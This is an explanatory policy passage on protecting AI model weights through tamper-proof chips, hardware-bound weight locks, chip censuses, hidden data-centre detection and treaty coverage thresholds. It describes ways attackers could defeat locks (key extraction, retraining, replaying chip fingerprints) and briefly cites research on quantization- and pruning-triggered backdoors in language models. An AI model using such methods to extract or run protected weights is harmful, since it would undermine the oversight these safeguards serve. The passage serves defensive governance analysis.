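- Countries could design a component together from scratch and make one another justify every choice. This would be most useful for the tamper-proof enclosure, since experts can check finished software and chip logic more easily than physical defences.
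- Each bloc could supply its own security processor. All data would pass through both, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. The blocs could also supply separate enclosures, one inside the other.
- Each bloc could design the enclosures for the other's chips, so that both had a reason to make them strong.

Doubling the processors protects well against forged approvals. Suppose, hypothetically, that each processor has a 5% chance of containing a flaw that lets an attacker release the weights. Requiring two processors to agree would cut the device's chance of failure from 5% to 0.25%, if the flaws are independent and one attacker can exploit both. Countries outside the two blocs could also trust the device, provided they didn't expect the blocs to collude. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the added overhead might be tolerable, for example if the total rose from 5% to 10%.

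Some parts would still have no duplicate. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that both sides would need to trust the enclosure around the mechanism that compares the outputs. A single company would also have designed the accelerator, which handles the weights in plaintext. If that company had hidden a flaw in the accelerator, two uncompromised security processors might not detect weights leaving in what looked like ordinary answers.

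The shut-off problem could get worse. If the device locks whenever the two processors disagree, either bloc can stop it by making its own processor give the wrong output. Aarne and Petrie see a related danger in letting one bloc design the other's guarantee processor, because a deliberate flaw could let the designing bloc restrict the other's chips in unexpected ways. A Chinese operator that feared an American off switch in an H20 would find one in the two-processor device too. China would hold the same power over American chips, which might discourage either side from using it, but both would accept a new vulnerability.

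None of these designs prevents a country from making chips without the protection. Aarne and Petrie write that the mechanism could not stop a state with its own chip factories from producing unprotected accelerators. Governments would have to keep renegotiating which chips needed protection, and Aarne and Petrie propose backing the agreement with inspections, a register of factories and national intelligence. Representatives of each bloc would watch production on site, and some machines might need an international official's permission before making a different design.

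Inspectors would at first have few memory suppliers to watch for the fastest Chinese accelerators. Epoch AI's model includes only two Chinese makers of HBM, CXMT and the much smaller XMC, although Epoch expects more makers by 2030. But half of the Ascends due in 2026 don't use HBM, so Huawei could keep making chips that hold large models even if inspectors accounted for every HBM stack.

China would also have to let foreign officials into an industry it is building to escape foreign control. If Beijing already wanted an agreement, a joint design would make this easier to accept, because China would no longer have to trust an American lock. But a joint design wouldn't give Beijing a reason to want an agreement, and it wouldn't affect the roughly 2.4 million Chinese accelerators already sold.

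## Can weights be made useless on other chips?

Weights can be made only partly useless on other chips, and so far this has been shown mostly in experiments on small models. Encryption stops protecting weights once somebody has a decrypted copy, so researchers have looked for ways to make a leaked copy run badly, or not at all, on hardware other than the chips it was meant for. The published methods could make outside chips slower or more awkward to use, but none would reliably stop a capable state that had the weights.

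### A key inside the chip

Chakraborty, Mondal and Srivastava (2020), in *Hardware-Assisted Intellectual Property Protection of Deep Learning Models*, proposed an early version called the Hardware Protected Neural Network (HPNN). A neural network consists of many units called neurons. Each one multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed function *g* to the total. HPNN gives each protected neuron a secret bit *k*, either 0 or 1, and changes the calculation to:

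output = *g*((−1)^*k* × weighted sum)

A neuron whose key bit is 1 flips the sign of its total. The developer trains the model with these flips in place, so the weights give good answers only on a chip that makes the same flips. The key is stored in the chip, so the developer can publish the weights. In tests on several network designs, accuracy fell by 73% to 80% without the key.

HPNN has one advantage over encryption. The chip never turns the weights back into an ordinary copy, so someone who copies them from a running machine still needs the key. But anyone who learns the key can flip the signs in software on any chip, and the developer knows the key from the start. HPNN therefore can't bind a developer or government that wants to break the rules. It also requires special circuitry in every participating chip.

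### Soft locks

*Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware*, by Eleanor Clifford and colleagues, explores locks that don't need a key stored in the chip. Their "soft" locks let the model run anywhere but make it inaccurate or slow on unauthorised hardware. These locks build on two ways of shrinking a model, quantisation (rounding the weights to fewer bits) and pruning (setting some weights to zero, which makes the model sparse). Chips support different number formats and vary in how well they handle sparse weights, so a developer could train a model to work well only in a form that suits the approved chips.

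The training minimises this quantity:

*L*(*f*ₐ(*x*), *y*) + λ(ε − *L*(*f*ᵤ(*x*), *y*))²

Here *L* measures the model's error on an input *x* with correct answer *y*. The first term rewards accuracy in the authorised form, *f*ₐ. The second pushes the error of the unauthorised form, *f*ᵤ, towards a high target ε, and λ sets the second term's weight. Clifford and colleagues set ε to 5. Random guessing among ten categories scores about 2.3 on the usual measure of error (cross-entropy), so the target for the unauthorised form is worse than guessing.

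They trained image models this way for 25 epochs (passes through the data) and BERT, a 2018 language model, for three. The table gives some of the results. Its last column shows how the original model performed in the unauthorised form, which separates the effect of the lock from that of compression.

| Model and task | Authorised → unauthorised form | Accuracy, authorised | Accuracy, unauthorised | Unauthorised form, no lock |
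|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, ten kinds of picture (CIFAR10) | Unpruned → 25% pruned | 0.93 | 0.10 | 0.93 |
| ResNet50, 100 kinds of picture (CIFAR100) | Unpruned → 5% pruned | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.78 |
| BERT, film reviews | Unpruned → 25% pruned | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| BERT, grammar | Unpruned → 50% pruned | 0.83 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ResNet18, pictures | 16-bit floating point → 8-bit integer | 0.90 | 0.28 | 0.88 |
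| ResNet18, pictures | 8-bit integer → 8-bit floating point | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.88 |

At its best, the lock is very effective. ResNet18 had an accuracy of 0.93 in the authorised form, but its accuracy was 0.83 lower in the unauthorised form, no better than random guessing. Pruning alone would not have lowered its accuracy. In the grammar test, the lock had almost no further effect on BERT because pruning half its weights had already ruined its performance.

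The attempt to separate two 8-bit formats failed. Accuracy in the authorised format fell from 0.88 to 0.47, and accuracy in the unauthorised format was only slightly lower. This is discouraging for a regime concerned with Chinese accelerators, because a lock against the conversion that let DeepSeek-R1 run on Huawei's Ascend 910C would have to separate the same two kinds of format, with the authorised and unauthorised formats swapped.

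The sparsity tests also appear to treat the ordinary, unpruned model as the authorised form. Any accelerator with enough memory can run an unpruned model, and nearly all can handle 16-bit numbers, so a thief could use the model unchanged. As tested, most of these locks would only stop a thief from compressing the model.

Preventing compression could still hinder a thief. A thief who couldn't compress a trillion-parameter model from 16 bits per weight to 4 would need four servers of eight A100s instead of one. But the developer couldn't compress the locked model for its own customers either, so it would need the extra servers too.

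A developer could instead authorise a form that only approved chips run quickly, so that outsiders had to imitate the missing feature in software. Clifford and colleagues measured the cost of such emulation using OPT-2.7B, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, on an Nvidia RTX A6000:

- Emulating support for sparse weights cut the speed from 4,692 to 2,468 tokens per second.
- Emulating 8-bit arithmetic cut it from 3,505 to 1,865.

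Both penalties were a little under a factor of two. For a single large matrix multiplication, they were about 2.7 and 3.5. The OPT tests measured only how fast the model processed its input, so they don't show whether a soft lock would work on OPT. In the sparse case, 99.5% of the weights were zero, far more than in any of the locks.

Someone with suitable data can also try to remove the lock by retraining the model. When Clifford and colleagues retrained ResNet models locked against 50% pruning, most of the accuracy came back within about five epochs, a fifth of the time it took to install the lock. Locks against 5% and 25% pruning resisted retraining better, and those models didn't regain the accuracy of an unlocked one. BERT recovered about as quickly as an ordinary pruned BERT learns the task. Adding random noise to the weights takes much less compute than retraining, and it restored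 a good deal of accuracy in some settings and hardly any in others.

Retraining a trillion-parameter model might take as much hardware as other fine-tuning, possibly up to about 200 A100s. A small criminal group might not manage that, but a government could. Only one group would have to do it once, because the repaired model is as easy to copy as the locked one.

### Hard locks

A hard lock scrambles the weights with a key derived from the chip's own physical behaviour. Another chip should produce the wrong key, and the model then does no better than guessing. In ordinary encryption a service has to store the key and release it, whereas here the chip generates the key whenever it loads the model. Clifford and colleagues propose three sources for such a device fingerprint:

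- **Clock counts.** A program counts how many clock cycles a GPU takes to do a series of additions. The answer has at most 20 bits, so there are about a million possible keys.
- **Rounding errors.** Chips that add numbers in different orders accumulate different rounding errors. Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, computed a sum whose exact value is 1 and got 0.99999994 on an A100 and 0.99999905 on an H100. A program can turn many such errors into a key.
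- **Start-up memory.** When a chip powers up, each cell of its fast internal memory (SRAM) tends to settle at 0 or 1 because of tiny manufacturing differences. The pattern is particular to that chip and can supply more than 256 bits. Engineers call this kind of fingerprint a physically unclonable function (PUF).

They then scrambled ResNet18 in three ways. In each case, the model was 95.4% accurate with the right key and 10% accurate, equivalent to random guessing, with a wrong one. The methods differ in how hard the key is to guess. If the developer uses a standard cipher (AES) alone, a wrong guess produces numbers that look nothing like weights, so an attacker can reject it immediately. If the developer shuffles the weights, or reshapes their distribution before encrypting them, a wrong guess looks plausible and the attacker has to run the model to test it.

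Trying every *b*-bit key takes 0.3 × 2^*b* seconds of processor time with the cipher alone, 1.3 × 2^*b* with reshaping and 2.7 × 2^*b* with shuffling. For the 20-bit clock count, that is about 4, 16 and 33 days on one processor, and many processors can share the work. Each guess would take much longer with a larger model.

An attacker with access to one approved card may not need to guess the key, because GPUs of the same model running the same software generally give the same clock count and rounding errors. Clifford and colleagues assume that the attacker has no approved hardware, which is optimistic for chips sold by the hundred thousand. Two different products, Nvidia's RTX 3090 Ti gaming card and its A40 data-centre card, also gave identical clock-count and rounding fingerprints when running the same software. Both fingerprints can change with the software version, so a routine update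 might lock out a legitimate owner.

Rounding errors have another weakness, because software can control the order of additions. *Verde* (2025) describes a software library that fixes this order so that different GPUs produce the same results. Also, a fingerprint shared by a whole product line can't distinguish an H100 whose owner has joined the regime from one whose owner has refused.

Start-up memory avoids most of these problems but is harder to use. In a 2025 poster on the same work, Clifford and colleagues wrote that the firmware support it needs was missing. Li and Merchant (2026), in *Toward Deployable Hardware Roots of Trust for Edge AI*, surveyed 37 ways to fingerprint existing devices through software. Start-up patterns are normally readable only while the device is booting. Other methods provoke errors by changing a processor's clock speed or voltage, but at the time of the survey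 nobody had demonstrated one on an unmodified commercial processor. A government that owns the data centre controls both the firmware and the operating system, and Li and Merchant warn that control of either may be enough to record a fingerprint and replay it.

Physical fingerprints are noisy as well. According to *PDF* (2026), a paper on using these fingerprints to trace copied models, changes in temperature, voltage and age can flip 1% to 5% of the bits on the same device. A single wrong bit makes an encryption key useless, and even at a 1% error rate, the chance of reading all 256 bits correctly is about 8%. Error correction can fix the wrong bits, but Li and Merchant found that few studies measure how much of the key's secrecy remains afterwards.

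The more basic problem is that the chip has to undo a hard lock to use the model. Dorfmeister, Ferrarotti and colleagues (2026), in *A PUF-Based Approach for Copy Protection of Intellectual Property*, tied four small networks to simulated fingerprints. Encrypting about 20% of the weights in one layer was enough to degrade the networks badly. But on the right machine, their program decrypts the model as it loads and leaves it readable in ordinary memory. *Deep-Lock* (2020) had already pointed out that someone can steal an unlocked model from memory.

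A participating chip could keep the restored weights inside its TEE. But the TEE would then provide most of the protection, and the fingerprint would be little more than another way to produce a key.

### Locks for large language models

None of the locks above was tested on a large text-generating model. ResNet18 has a little over 10 million parameters, about a hundred-thousandth as many as a trillion-parameter model. A small amount of newer work covers language models, but most of it aims to protect models on phones and other small devices. The language-model schemes reviewed in *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026) are largely of this kind. One of them, *TransLinkGuard* (2024), rearranges a model's weights so that the model works normally only if a protected part of the device authorises each request.

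In *LLA*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) present the closest thing to a lock for data-centre chips. They tested four language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and found that HPNN's sign flips caused only slight damage in most settings. Large models tolerate a lot of disruption. Llama 2 13B, for example, performs only slightly worse with a quarter of its layers removed.

Their own method therefore targets a few neurons that have an outsized influence on the output. It rearranges the weights connected to these neurons, and a small circuit in the accelerator uses a secret key to shuffle the neurons' values to match. Without the right key, the models were unusable in every configuration tested. A 7,168-bit key added less than 0.1% to the computation.

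Keeping the weights scrambled even while the model runs is much closer to what a regime would need, because a copy taken from the chip's memory would be useless on an A100 or a gaming card. But every approved accelerator would have to include the new circuit, and a key extracted from one chip would unlock every copy that uses that key.

The security tests were also modest. Li and colleagues gave each attack two hours on a workstation with one GPU. The attacks returned up to 86% of the protected neurons to their original places when 256 were protected, and at most 38% when 8,192 were. A state could use far more time and hardware. Li and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with enough computing power might train a replacement for the locked part of the model, which lies within a single block of layers.

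Another approach divides the work between a TEE and an ordinary accelerator. In *Amulet* (2025), the accelerator calculates with scrambled weights, and the TEE works only before and after that calculation. This could let chips without their own TEE run a locked model. *Amulet* includes a proof that the scrambled weights reveal nothing about the originals, but *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) finds that no combination of common scrambling operations can fully hide the weights. It would be unwise to base a treaty on this method before researchers know which versions are safe.

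Soft locks for language models have had even less attention. *Fewer Weights, More Problems* (2025) and *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) show that a language model's behaviour can depend on pruning or number format, but both treat this as a security threat rather than a way to lock a model.

The most extreme proposal is to build the weights into the chip's transistors. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes this as making the model inseparable from the hardware. Customers would then have no file to copy, but the developer and the chip factory would still have one. The developer would also need new chips for each new model.

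### How much cost and delay?

Clifford and colleagues write that "none of the mechanisms described in this paper on their own provide security", and they intend their locks to complement encryption. Unlike encryption, a soft lock stays in the weights after a leak. It might frustrate people trying to fit a leaked model onto a few gaming cards, at least until somebody publishes a repaired version.

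The measured penalties are small for a government, which can make up for a halved speed by using twice as many chips. If the stock of outside chips grew as fast as the whole market, about 2.5 times a year, it would double in roughly nine months. A locking regime might welcome that delay after a leak, but it shouldn't treat outside chips as harmless because of it.

Locks are also harder to apply to the mixed fleets of chips that developers use in practice. A developer that serves a model on Nvidia GPUs, TPUs and Trainium chips would need one version that works on all three, or a separate version for each. If there were separate versions, a thief could take whichever one best suited the available hardware. Updates add to the work because even modest fine-tuning can overwrite existing key-based locks, according to *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025).

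For a treaty partner, the biggest weakness of these locks, as with encryption, is that the developer could keep an unlocked copy of the model. Soft locks, fingerprint locks and the method of Li and colleagues all start from a finished, ordinary model.

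## Can the chips outside the regime be found and brought in?

Governments could probably find most of the chips outside the regime, because a few companies own most data-centre accelerators and their biggest sites are hard to hide. But a state that sets out to hide chips might keep tens of thousands of H100-equivalents, and nobody has a realistic plan for collecting gaming cards. Limiting the damage from a leak requires dealing with the hardware, because locks built into the weights would only slow down a state that already has a plaintext copy.

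### Counting from makers' records

The obvious first step is a census, which Aarne and Petrie would compile from chipmakers' sales records and any existing government registries. They think it could reach very high coverage fairly easily, partly because export rules already require many owners to keep records. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty under which officials would also collect the records of server makers such as Dell and Supermicro, then compare all the sales with what owners declare.

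Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, use the data behind Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* to gauge how much is publicly known about who owns the world's AI chips. Of an estimated 20.2 million chips, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million (78%) to named companies. Another 1.12 million belonged to Chinese companies as a group, and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller and unknown owners.

Koopmanschap and Barten call these units chips, but they are almost certainly H100e. The figure for China is 1.12 million, which is too low for a count of chips because ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers legally bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20s alone. It is also 5.5% of the total, which matches Epoch AI's estimate that Chinese companies had just over 5% of the world's AI computing power. Since a single H20 counts as only about 0.15 H100e, the total gives little idea of how many devices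 inspectors would have to look for.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. They treat this figure, which is a judgement and not a measurement, as an approximate upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. A million H100s could hold 125,000 copies of a trillion-parameter model. The limit also depends on companies' records being honest, and Aarne and Petrie warn that governments may be able to make companies under their jurisdiction falsify them.

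Even a perfect sales record may not show where the chips are. Epoch AI tracks who owns chips, not who uses them, and it counts a chip as sold when the vendor delivers it to an immediate customer, which may be a server assembler. It doesn't assign smuggled chips to China, so its figures presumably count many of them under other buyers. In a separate project that looked only for large data centres, it had located sites holding only about 15% of the 20.2 million.

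### Searching for undeclared sites

Someone has to physically search for any chips missing from the records. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's description of sites of different sizes with the dates by which Scher and colleagues hope to have them registered. The copy counts assume a trillion-parameter model at 4 bits per weight, with eight H100s per copy.

| Site, H100e | Power | From outside | Copies it could hold | Registered by |
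|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large buildings with their own electricity infrastructure | 12,500 | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers beside an unusually small building | 1,250 | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or supermarket | 125 | Day 10 |
| 100 | 100 kW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 12 | Day 100 |
| 16 | 16 kW | Nothing unusual | 2 | Year 2 |

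A data centre can be detected mainly by its cooling. A site with 10,000 H100e needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor, but it has to get rid of 10 MW of heat. Only 3% of American commercial buildings up to about nine times that floor area have a cooling tower. A site with 1,000 H100e can use air-cooled chillers, which many ordinary buildings have.

Sites of about 10,000 H100e are therefore mostly detectable if they are not deliberately concealed, and smaller sites are much harder to detect. The evidence for this limit is thin and comes mainly from a program by Joshua Clymer that recognises data centres in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single open analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

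Electricity records are of limited use for finding hidden data centres because many other businesses use as much power. Between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 MW, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. Between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres draw more than 0.1 MW, and far more businesses have a similar load. A state can also keep a data centre off the grid by generating its own power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* makes a similar point about a site with 5,000 H100s, which would use about as much electricity as 5,500 American homes. It recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of looking for secret data centres.

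If a state actively conceals its sites, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, though they think the upper end would be difficult to hide. Going by Artificial Analysis's agent benchmark, 10,000 H200s could support about 14,000 coding agents on a model the size of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is plenty for a secret cyber programme.

More computing power will also fit below the detection limit over time, because satellites and meters detect heat and power use, and chips are getting more efficient. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts the improvement in performance per watt at about 1.6 times a year. At that rate, a 10 MW site that holds 10,000 H100e today could hold about 26,000 in two years.

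Scher and colleagues are more optimistic about small sites, mainly because they count on help from the government concerned. A government could plausibly find most clusters of 100 H100e that private owners are hiding, because it can demand reports, question technicians, run sting operations against smugglers and search warehouses. A foreign inspector has none of these powers if the government itself is hiding the chips. For that case, Scher and colleagues suggest whistleblower programmes, challenge inspections and visits to every aluminium smelter to check that none has been turned into a data centre. They concede that these measures may not provide enough assurance against a country that undermines the search.

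### Registering the chips and moving them

Under the draft treaty, each country would register its clusters within 120 days, listing the chips' location, type, number and connections, and their serial numbers where it has them. It would update the list at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. But the same paper's timetable allows two years for clusters of 16 to 100 H100e, so the 120-day deadline looks unrealistic for the smallest clusters.

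Aarne and Petrie would register individual data-centre chips, including those without a flexHEG. Inspectors would make random visits to check that the registered owner still has a chip and hasn't added it to a powerful, unregistered cluster. Because a register is cheap to maintain, Aarne and Petrie would include fairly weak chips. If those chips later proved more dangerous than expected, inspectors would already know where they were.

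Registration works only for chips that someone has declared or investigators have found. An owner could leave chips bought through an intermediary undeclared, or report working chips as scrapped.

Scher and colleagues would go further and gather the chips into monitored sites. Data centres above 10,000 H100e could mostly stay where they are, while clusters under 1,000 would move. Owners would keep their chips and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do, and governments could offer compensation or cheap electricity to owners who come forward. Inspectors would have fewer places to watch and could cut the power to a whole building at once.

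Consolidation alone doesn't stop a chip from running a leaked model. The draft treaty mainly restricts training and lets people keep using existing models, many of which have public weights. Scher and colleagues write that if a model were dangerous merely to run, governments would have to control inference too, with more invasive measures. The same applies to a regime meant to prevent the use of stolen weights, which would have to check what each monitored chip is running.

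### Retrofitting old chips

Engineers could turn some existing chips into participating ones by fitting each with a flexHEG-style enclosure and security processor. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that a simple version would take one to two years to develop and another year to manufacture and fit. That version would only prove where a chip is, and enforcing a weight lock would take more work.

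Scher and colleagues expect two to five years of research before hardware could be used to govern chips securely from a distance. After that, they think retrofitting might take one or two years if inspectors were already tracking the chips, while bringing in new chips might take perhaps four years.

Retrofitting a chip requires physical access to it, so this can't reach hidden stock. Aarne and Petrie hope to recall only "some fraction" of the chips in the census. New firmware can be sent to chips anywhere, but owners can choose not to install it. Scher and colleagues suggest bundling location tracking with important security patches, which might persuade a company or a hobbyist to install it but wouldn't persuade a state with a secret data centre.

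The alternative is to replace the chips, which Baker and colleagues calculate would cost $120 billion for four million H100s at $30,000 each. Inspectors would then have to make sure the old chips didn't turn up elsewhere.

### Monitoring chips from outside

Inspectors could also leave a chip as it is and attach instruments around it. Baker and colleagues describe two approaches.

A network tap copies a random sample of the data passing between chips or servers, and inspectors compare it with what the owner says the machines were doing. The most thorough taps would require manufacturers to redesign hardware, because some of the fastest connections are built into the same package as the chip. Inspectors must also be able to read the traffic, so if the chips encrypt it, as Blackwell GPUs can, the owner has to share the key, and sharing it may weaken the protection of the weights.

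Analog sensors measure quantities such as power use and temperature. Inspectors use the readings to estimate how much computing the chips did and check whether the owner's declared work accounts for it. They can also rerun parts of that work on computers that both sides trust. Keeping the errors small might require a sensor for every accelerator, which would mean making and installing millions of them.

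External monitoring suits cases where a small fraction of the computing can go unexplained, but with model weights even a small fraction may matter a lot. If the sensors at a site with 10,000 A100s have an error of 1%, the owner could divert 100 cards without anyone noticing. That is enough to fill 12 servers, each able to hold a trillion-parameter model. Baker and colleagues accept that small deployments could go undetected within the sensors' margin of error. They think taps or security features on the chip might do better, perhaps well enough to verify that a model never leaves approved hardware.

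*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes one of the more practical ways to verify a training ban, which is to limit the bandwidth between groups of, say, 128 chips. The text of a model's answers could still get out, but not the much larger volume of data that chips exchange during a big training run. The limit would not stop anyone from running a leaked model, because that is inference, which the limit is designed to allow.

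### Switching chips off or destroying them

If inspectors can't tell what a group of chips is doing, the draft treaty requires the owner to switch them off, and inspectors keep checking that they stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten regard complete shutdown as a dependable last resort because nobody has to interpret what a chip is computing. But a state that leaves the agreement can switch the chips back on and run any plaintext weights it has kept.

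Destroying chips removes them permanently. Scher and colleagues would count broken and surplus chips as working until officials had certified their destruction, and would ban salvaging parts without permission, so that an owner couldn't write off a batch of chips and quietly repair them. Governments might buy broken chips at a reduced price for the same reason. The Chemical Weapons Convention offers some precedent, since its members declared 97 production facilities and have verifiably destroyed most of them.

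A country could destroy every chip it has declared and still keep an undeclared reserve. That reserve would be worth more once other countries had destroyed their own chips, so destruction makes it more important to have a good census first.

### Preventing new outside chips

Oversight of factories can't do anything about existing chips, but it can stop the number outside the regime from growing. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if every new accelerator goes straight into the regime, the search for hidden chips only has to succeed once, when the agreement starts.

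Controlling AI chips is easier than most arms control because a few companies dominate the supply chain. ASML alone makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines used to print the most advanced chips. TSMC of Taiwan manufactures almost all leading processors, and three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* counts fewer than 20 factories that make cutting-edge AI chips. Under the draft treaty, inspectors would follow each chip through manufacturing, testing, packaging and installation, and any plant they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

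Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret factory for frontier chips infeasible today. Their argument is less reassuring about the security of model weights, because a stolen model also runs on older chips such as the A100. They accept that factory controls become less effective as less advanced chips become dangerous, but they expect hidden data centres to become a problem sooner.

Inspectors also need to know which chips to track. Scher and colleagues would identify AI chips partly by their large amounts of high-bandwidth memory, but Huawei's 950PR doesn't use any. The treaty would restrict exports of ordinary processors to non-members if they were made with 28-nanometre or more advanced technology, but members could trade them freely. A member could therefore keep buying server processors with enough memory to hold a large model.

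### Where to draw the line

Proposals differ widely in how much hardware an owner could keep without oversight.

| Proposal | What it covers | Gaming GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Any cluster above 16 H100e or 1,280 GB of accelerator memory | Covered only in clusters above the limit |
| Aarne and Petrie | Registration of data-centre chips | Exempt, with checks on stockpiling |
| Baker and colleagues | Thousands of high-end chips used for months | Too small-scale to cover, unless pooled in huge numbers |
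| Koopmanschap and Barten | AI accelerators, at any threshold | Out of scope, as are CPUs |

Some plans set the limit in operations per second. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's summary, *A Narrow Path* would require a licence above 10^17, or about 100 H100s, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* would require one above 10^18, or about 1,000 H100s.

The limit of 16 H100e is based on how long training would take. Sixteen H100s, working at half their peak 8-bit speed, need about a week to do 10^22 operations, the level at which the draft treaty would begin to monitor training. They need two years to reach 10^24, the level at which it would ban training. Sixteen H100s also cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals own that many. Scher and colleagues expect even this limit to be hard to enforce, but say it might have to be lowered to eight.

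Such a limit works because the computation needed for training accumulates over time. An owner with half the chips needs twice as long, and with too few chips the project isn't worth doing. But a machine can start running a model as soon as it has enough memory to hold the weights, and with less it can hardly run the model at all. For weight custody, a limit on memory therefore makes more sense than a limit on arithmetic.

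Under a limit of 16 H100e based only on arithmetic, somebody could keep 50 A100s outside the regime, since each counts as only about a third of an H100. Those cards can have 4,000 GB of memory between them, enough for seven copies of a trillion-parameter model. With the 1,280 GB memory limit, they could keep only 16 such cards, enough for two copies. Scher and colleagues included the memory limit to prevent secret training spread over many small sites, but it is more useful for custody than the arithmetic limit they treat as primary.

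Two copies may still be too many. Preventing even one would require a limit below 500 GB, or six A100s, so every standard eight-card A100 server would need monitoring. The limit would also have to count ordinary memory, because a server processor with enough of it can run the same model slowly. Smaller models would need an even lower limit.

Another problem is that the treaty defines a cluster as chips that share a site, have fast connections or work together. That definition suits training, in which chips constantly exchange results, but separate copies of a model don't need to communicate. A state could put two servers of eight H100s in each of 500 buildings and run 1,000 copies without exceeding the limit at any site. The treaty forbids owners from splitting up their chips to avoid the rules, but inspectors would have to discover that the 500 sites belonged together.

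### Should gaming cards be exempt?

Most proposals don't cover gaming cards, and there are good reasons for this when the concern is large-scale training. Aarne and Petrie argue that states and big companies couldn't use them in large numbers without inspectors or intelligence agencies noticing. They also doubt that enough cards exist for anyone to stockpile a serious training cluster, and buying a larger share of the supply would look more suspicious. Inspectors could ask distributors to prove that a random sample of cards had gone to ordinary customers. Governments might also tax fast networking features so that most new consumer chips would be hard to combine.

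Recalling the cards people already own would be impractical. Restricting only new cards would do little to hinder criminals, who could buy used ones, and it would burden everyone else.

The case against exemption is that doing something dangerous takes less and less hardware. Scher and colleagues warn that if algorithms keep improving at their recent pace, ordinary consumer computers will eventually be dangerous. They would restrict AI research to prevent this, rather than monitor people's computers, which they consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that people already run small models on laptops, and that governments might need to monitor those machines as well if one of the models became a serious threat.

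The argument for exempting these cards doesn't cover the case where model weights have already leaked. Aarne and Petrie rely on flexHEGs to keep powerful models away from malicious owners of exempt cards, which is reasonable if the lock is the main defence. But a limit on outside hardware is a backup for when the lock fails, and those owners could then use their cards to run the leaked models.

Exempting the cards is still better than banning them, because a ban would be intrusive and would miss most of the cards that already exist. But with an exemption, a regime can't guarantee that nobody outside it is running a leaked model that fits on a rack of these cards.

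## How complete must chip coverage be?

No realistic level of chip coverage can stop someone from running a single copy of a leaked model. Coverage in the high nineties could still prevent anyone from running the model at the scale of a large AI company, and coverage above 99% could make it hard to train a rival model in secret.

Scher (2026) writes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that chip monitoring is only as effective as its coverage of the relevant stock, and leaves to other work how much coverage is enough. The simple model below gives rough answers, but it is an illustration, not a published estimate.

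### From a percentage to a number of copies

The model has two steps:

uncovered stock = (1 − coverage) × world stock

possible copies = uncovered stock ÷ hardware per copy

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world stock at about 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025. Perhaps 12 to 16 million H100e were already running, and the rest were waiting to be installed. The model includes the uninstalled chips because someone could divert them before their buyers install them.

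In the model, each copy runs on a server with eight A100s, which can hold a trillion parameters at 4 bits per weight. Epoch AI counts an A100 as about 0.315 H100e, so the server comes to about 2.5 H100e.

According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. Vendors had sold about 16 million H100e by the third quarter of 2025. Extrapolating at the 2.6-fold rate gives about 42 million by autumn 2026, while adding up quarterly sales projected at their recent growth rate gives about 39 million.

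| Coverage | Uncovered, of 20 million H100e | Possible copies | Uncovered, of 42 million H100e | Possible copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2,000,000 | 800,000 | 4,200,000 | 1,680,000 |
| 99% | 200,000 | 80,000 | 420,000 | 168,000 |
| 99.9% | 20,000 | 8,000 | 42,000 | 16,800 |
| 99.99% | 2,000 | 800 | 4,200 | 1,680 |

With a worldwide stock of 20 million chips, coverage would have to reach about 99.99999% to rule out even one copy, so inspectors couldn't miss a single eight-card server.

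The number of copies also depends on which chips stay outside the lock. One copy fits on eight of Nvidia's H20s (1.2 H100e), four of Huawei's 910Cs (about 3), two GB300s (5) or eight H100s (8). The 200,000 H100e left outside at 99% coverage could therefore hold from 25,000 to 167,000 copies. Even the lowest figure is far above one, so the choice of chip doesn't change the conclusion about a single copy.

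Coverage is much more useful against projects that need a lot of hardware. The next table shows how much coverage would leave too few uncovered chips for each of several purposes, on the pessimistic assumption that one party holds them all.

| Purpose | H100e needed | Coverage needed, 20 million | Coverage needed, 42 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| One running copy | 2.5 | 99.99999% | 99.999994% |
| Ten thousand coding agents, on H200s | 7,100 | 99.96% | 99.98% |
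| Training a model like Meituan's LongCat 2.0 | 17,000 | 99.92% | 99.96% |
| Repeating the Grok 4 training run in 100 days | 100,000 | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| A fleet the size of OpenAI's at the end of 2025 | 1,700,000 | 91.5% | 96% |

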